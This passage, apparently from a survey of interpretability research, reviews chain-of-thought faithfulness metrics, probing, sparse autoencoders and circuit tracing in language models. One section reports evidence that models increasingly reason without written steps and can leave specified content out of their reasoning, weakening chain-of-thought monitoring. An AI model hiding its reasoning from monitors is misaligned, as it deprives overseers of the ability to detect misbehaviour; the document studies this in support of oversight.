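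Changing the model's weights instead of its prompt mostly lowered the scores, but the pattern across metrics stayed similar. Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. The experiment gives good reason to distrust all of these metrics, but it can't establish how bad each one is.

### Metrics that reward different things

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that two metrics gave conflicting results for about half of the self-explanations examined, across six datasets and four models. One metric averages three scores, including whether the model changes its answer when someone rewrites the explanation to support another answer. The other, adapted from Madsen and colleagues' self-consistency check, gives a yes-or-no result.

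Some of this disagreement comes from the cut-off. To compare the metrics, Dhaini and colleagues called the top quarter of explanations on the averaged score faithful and the rest unfaithful. If the other metric calls a share $q$ of the explanations faithful and the two are unrelated, they should disagree on a share

$$0.25\,(1-q) + 0.75\,q = 0.25 + 0.5\,q.$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is exactly half. But at $q = 0.75$ the two metrics would disagree on at least half of the explanations even if they ranked them in the same order, because one metric accepts three times as many as the other. The disagreement rate alone therefore can't show whether the metrics measure different things, but it does mean that someone who reports only one of them could reach the opposite verdict by choosing the other.

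In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training models on one metric and checking whether the others improve. Their method, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought for each question, scores them, and trains the model to write chains like the highest-scoring one. They applied it to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about science and logic. They left out hint tests because the results depend on how researchers decide whether a chain has acknowledged the hint.

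Another test, used alongside Lanham and colleagues' four tests and CC-SHAP, makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and then answer the question again. If unlearning changes the answer for two of a chain's five steps, the chain scores 0.4. This test probes the model's internals more directly than editing the text does, but it can test only knowledge that the chain states.

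Training on this unlearning score improved the other metrics in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. It improved the other three tests less reliably, in 45 of 72 cases on science and 51 of 72 on logic. Random changes would give about 36 in each set. The gains could also be small. On science questions, training with filler tokens raised the unlearning score by 0.04, about 83% of the gain from training on that score directly.

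Unsurprisingly, some of these tests conflict. A model that ignores its chain of thought will keep its answer whether someone rewords the chain or inserts a mistake into it, so it scores well on the paraphrasing test and badly on the mistake test. Ignoring a mistake can also be sensible. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model may treat "2 + 3 = 6" as a typo.

### Intervening on the features behind the answer

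Parcalabescu and Frank's objection calls for tests that look inside the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare a model's inner state when it answers directly with its state when it answers after a chain of thought. A sparse autoencoder translates both states into lists of active features. The researchers then remove the features that appear in both lists from the direct run and measure the fall in the answer's probability:

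$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid \text{original state}) - P(\hat y \mid \text{state without the shared features}).$$

A large fall in probability suggests that the direct answer depends on features that the chain of thought also activates. In five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, removing these shared features usually lowered the probability considerably, while removing the same number of other features had little effect. The effect of removing shared features generally peaked in the middle-to-late layers, and within a model family it was larger overall for bigger models.

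Overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of this effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. Measuring only how similar the features are would therefore have shown little about whether they matter. In a case study, important shared features also didn't always appear in the written reasoning.

This is better evidence than matching outputs, but it doesn't quite test the explanation. The shared features might include some that the model needs to produce any answer at all, such as those for the answer's format. Removing these would lower the answer's probability regardless of what the chain of thought contained. The researchers also considered only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought, which are the questions where it needs one least.

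Another approach looks for signs of unfaithfulness in a model's hidden states without altering them. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on how these states change across layers and over the course of the model's reasoning. Averaged over five datasets, its balanced accuracy was 0.749 for a Qwen 3 model and 0.737 for a Llama 3.1 model, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best rival methods and 0.5 for guessing. The classifier learned from reasoning chains already labelled faithful or unfaithful, so its accuracy measures agreement with those labels, including any that are wrong.

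### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

Models may still be capable of explaining themselves. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models were poor at predicting their own behaviour but that fine-tuning improved this. Madsen and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest training a model on one type of self-explanation and checking whether other types improve too, because a model that has merely learned to pass one test shouldn't get better at the rest. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) examines this question using lists of important words, redactions and edited inputs. The FaithMATE results are mildly encouraging because most of the gains carried over to other metrics.

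The strongest argument that chains of thought reflect a model's reasoning comes from tasks the model can't do without them. If a model solves a problem only when it writes out the intermediate steps, the answer must depend on what it wrote. Parcalabescu and Frank criticise Lanham and colleagues' tests because the chains barely improved accuracy there, so a model that ignored a damaged chain may not have needed it. Even when a model does need the chain, it might benefit from the extra tokens without using their ordinary meaning. The filler-token test partly checks for this by using dots, which provide the extra tokens without the words.

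Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should monitor chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods, even though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Monitoring can be useful even if the chain is an incomplete account of the model's computation, as long as it reveals such signs often enough. They also warn that the ability to monitor chains of thought may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

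By December 2026 there was evidence that several of the properties that make language models possible to monitor were weakening. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reported this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated.

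One test used maths problems that models had to solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested before it was about 6 minutes. If an earlier model solved a 20-minute problem with a chain of thought, it probably needed the chain. GPT-6 Astra may not need it, so we can no longer infer from a problem's difficulty that the written steps produced the answer.

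Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't measure how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

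## Methods that read the network's inner states

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its hidden states, which should reveal differences that don't appear in its outputs. But they need a further procedure to make those numbers readable. Because they apply it after training, to a model not designed for it, the result is another post-hoc explanation, which can also be unfaithful.

### Information a model has but doesn't use

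A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's hidden states. To find out whether BERT represents parts of speech, researchers collect the hidden states of many words, label each word with its part of speech, and train the probe on these pairs. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that BERT uses it, because the probe is a separate program with its own training. Madsen and colleagues give this limitation as one reason for building concepts into Steerling-8B instead of looking for them afterwards.

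Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test use by removing the property and checking whether the model gets worse. If the probe computes its prediction from $Wh$, they replace the hidden state $h$ with $Ph$, where $P$ is a projection chosen so that

$$WP = 0.$$

"Amnesic Probing" tests whether BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, when it predicts a word. The method trains a linear probe to read the property from a hidden state $h$, then applies a projection $P$ that removes the direction the probe reads. If $h$ is (3, 2) and the probe reads only the first number, $Ph$ is (0, 2). Another probe may still find the property in what remains, so the method repeats both steps until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts the word from the altered state. As a control, the paper removes the same number of random directions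 instead.

In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was about 94%:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
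| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet BERT predicts words slightly better when that information is removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

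The first row is less convincing, because removing 738 of a hidden state's 768 dimensions leaves almost nothing of it, whichever property was targeted. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties they tried. In those two cases, their random control deleted at least 765 of the 768 directions, so the comparison is also weak evidence about syntax.

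They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average hidden state of words with that label and the average for all other words. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could detect. For syntactic roles, each method removes only 41 directions, and removing 41 random ones hardly affects accuracy. In their repetition of the experiment, the original method lowered BERT's accuracy by 85 percentage points, mean projection by 15 and LEACE by 7. BERT therefore seems to use syntactic roles, but far less than the first experiment suggested, and the size of the effect still depends on the removal method. Even a small effect is hard to interpret, because all three methods target only linear information. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers could sometimes recover a property that had been removed from an earlier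 one.

### Features from a second network

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a model's features without labels. The autoencoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a long list of activities $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

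The standard training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second adds up the activities, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the hidden state, and people name the feature by reading texts that activate it. The formula doesn't account for what the model does with $x$ in its next layer. Researchers have assumed that if a few features rebuild the state well, the model uses those features.

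Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose key parts stayed random. One version keeps the feature directions fixed at random values, and another fixes the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active. A third lets the directions move during training, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. These are the results for one design on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features of which about 160 are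 active at a time:

| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The concepts include sentiment and the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, a researcher copies feature activities from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. For a fourth measure, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature. The trained autoencoder scored 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the version kept near its random start.

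In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained autoencoders, with gaps of 0.06 for variation explained, 0.03 for both the descriptions and finding concepts, and none for editing. This favours the baselines because they use the best one on each measure, and no single baseline reaches all four figures. Trained autoencoders were also significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on concepts and editing, and in all the comparisons on variation explained.

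The near-random version is also less random than its name suggests. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the concept score fell only to 0.637 and the editing score only to 0.681.

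So a high score on these measures is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. With tens of thousands of features, some will match "French" or "positive review" by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe the experiment as a criticism of the evaluations, and it doesn't show that trained features are meaningless. Every version of the autoencoder, including those with random parts, was fitted to hidden states from a trained model. A feature with a random encoder may therefore pick up real structure in those states without being a unit the model uses.

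Researchers were already checking explanations against random baselines in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues compared image heat maps from trained networks with those from the same networks after randomising their weights. If the two look alike, the heat map can't be showing what the network learned. The closest equivalent for autoencoders is to train one on a language model with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite researchers who did this and still found features.

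If features belong to the model, separate autoencoder training runs should also find the same ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same feature in the largest run, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of such features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million for the design in the table above, and from 28% to 47% for the standard design. The smaller runs reconstructed the hidden states almost as well as the largest. In one loosely matched pair, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

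Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the random seed. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values. Some of the agreement may therefore come from those shared starting values, and independent runs could agree less. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing only the seed produced substantially different features. They also cite a more reassuring finding that the unstable features contribute little to reconstructing the state and fall within groups of directions that do recur.

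### Tracing a computation through Claude

To test a proposed circuit, researchers can copy inner values from one run into another, as He and colleagues did with attention heads, and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. Researchers at Anthropic extended the approach to features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build what they call an attribution graph in four steps:

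1. Train a second network to imitate the small per-position networks in the model's layers (the $m_i^l$ terms) using sparse features.
2. For one prompt, put these features in place of the originals, keep the attention weights that the model computed, and add an error term wherever the imitation is off.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one.
4. Remove the weak links and group related features by hand.

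With attention held fixed, the input to feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier features and error terms,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term in the sum is one link in the graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

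Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, with a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the paths produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method, which is the one taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process.

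The traced account is only a hypothesis about Claude, but part of it has passed a separate test. The same last-digit feature is active when Claude fills in the year of a journal citation, which requires adding the volume number to the founding date. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Tests that use only text, like the ones with inserted words or hints, couldn't have shown what Claude did instead of the school method.

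These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The companion paper names several reasons:

- **The imitation is imperfect.** In a smaller 18-layer model, the version built from features chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. On a single prompt the outputs match exactly, but only because the error terms make up the difference, much as the residual does in Steerling. In one disguised request for malware, nearly everything on the disguised words was error.
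- **Attention is left unexplained.** On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It skips how the model knew that 1945 was right.
- **The same outputs may come from different mechanisms.** When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the imitation and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they drifted apart over further layers.

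### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a circuit that passed every test perfectly would be the only one to do so. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try every possible circuit.

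They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error when everything else was deleted. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently read as logic gates in 536 ways. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could be carrying out the steps of each. For example, "exclusive or" can be computed as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested each match by replacing inner states and checking that the output always changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

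The totals exaggerate the conflict because a circuit with one idle connection added counts as a new circuit, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections in real language models were largely interchangeable. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so the test gives little evidence for ruling out explanations. Even so, some conflict remains, because two different algorithms passed the same test perfectly in one network.

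The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues concede that these networks are far from a large language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

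They leave open whether an explanation must be unique, the same question that divided researchers over attention weights. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that makes this possible is enough. Finding out which algorithm the network runs is harder, because the two candidates can't both be correct.

### How much an intervention proves

Researchers who work on circuits can reply that they have causal evidence, which heat maps of attention weights lack. Deleting a word is a causal test too, as Hase and colleagues conceded, but inner interventions can test a step between input and output, and their predictions can be very specific. A heat map that highlights "Dallas" implies that the answer should change without that word. The attribution graph implied that replacing the Texas features with California ones would produce "Sacramento", out of a vocabulary of many thousands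 of tokens. That result is hard to explain if the Texas features had nothing to do with state capitals.

The swap is limited evidence of how Claude normally reaches its answer, because Claude also had its shortcut from Dallas to Austin and the experiment doesn't measure how much each path normally contributes. An intervention can also activate a path that is normally inactive, an objection that Méloux and colleagues take from an earlier dispute over such methods. The altered states may also differ from those the model normally produces, just as a sentence with a word removed differs from its normal input. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal activity, and had to inject some replacements more strongly than others, notably when the replacement wasn't a US state. Ameisen and colleagues usually altered whole groups of features and reported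 the layer where the effect was largest, so their tests are much coarser than the graphs.

Interventions are therefore better at refuting an explanation than at establishing one. If the California swap had left "Austin" in place, that would have been strong evidence against the explanation that the model reached Austin through Texas. The swap did change the answer, but other explanations could predict the same result. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about using their method to audit models for deception or hidden goals. They think it may catch some problems by luck, but that finding none should reassure an auditor only slightly, since the method could easily have missed the part of the computation that mattered.
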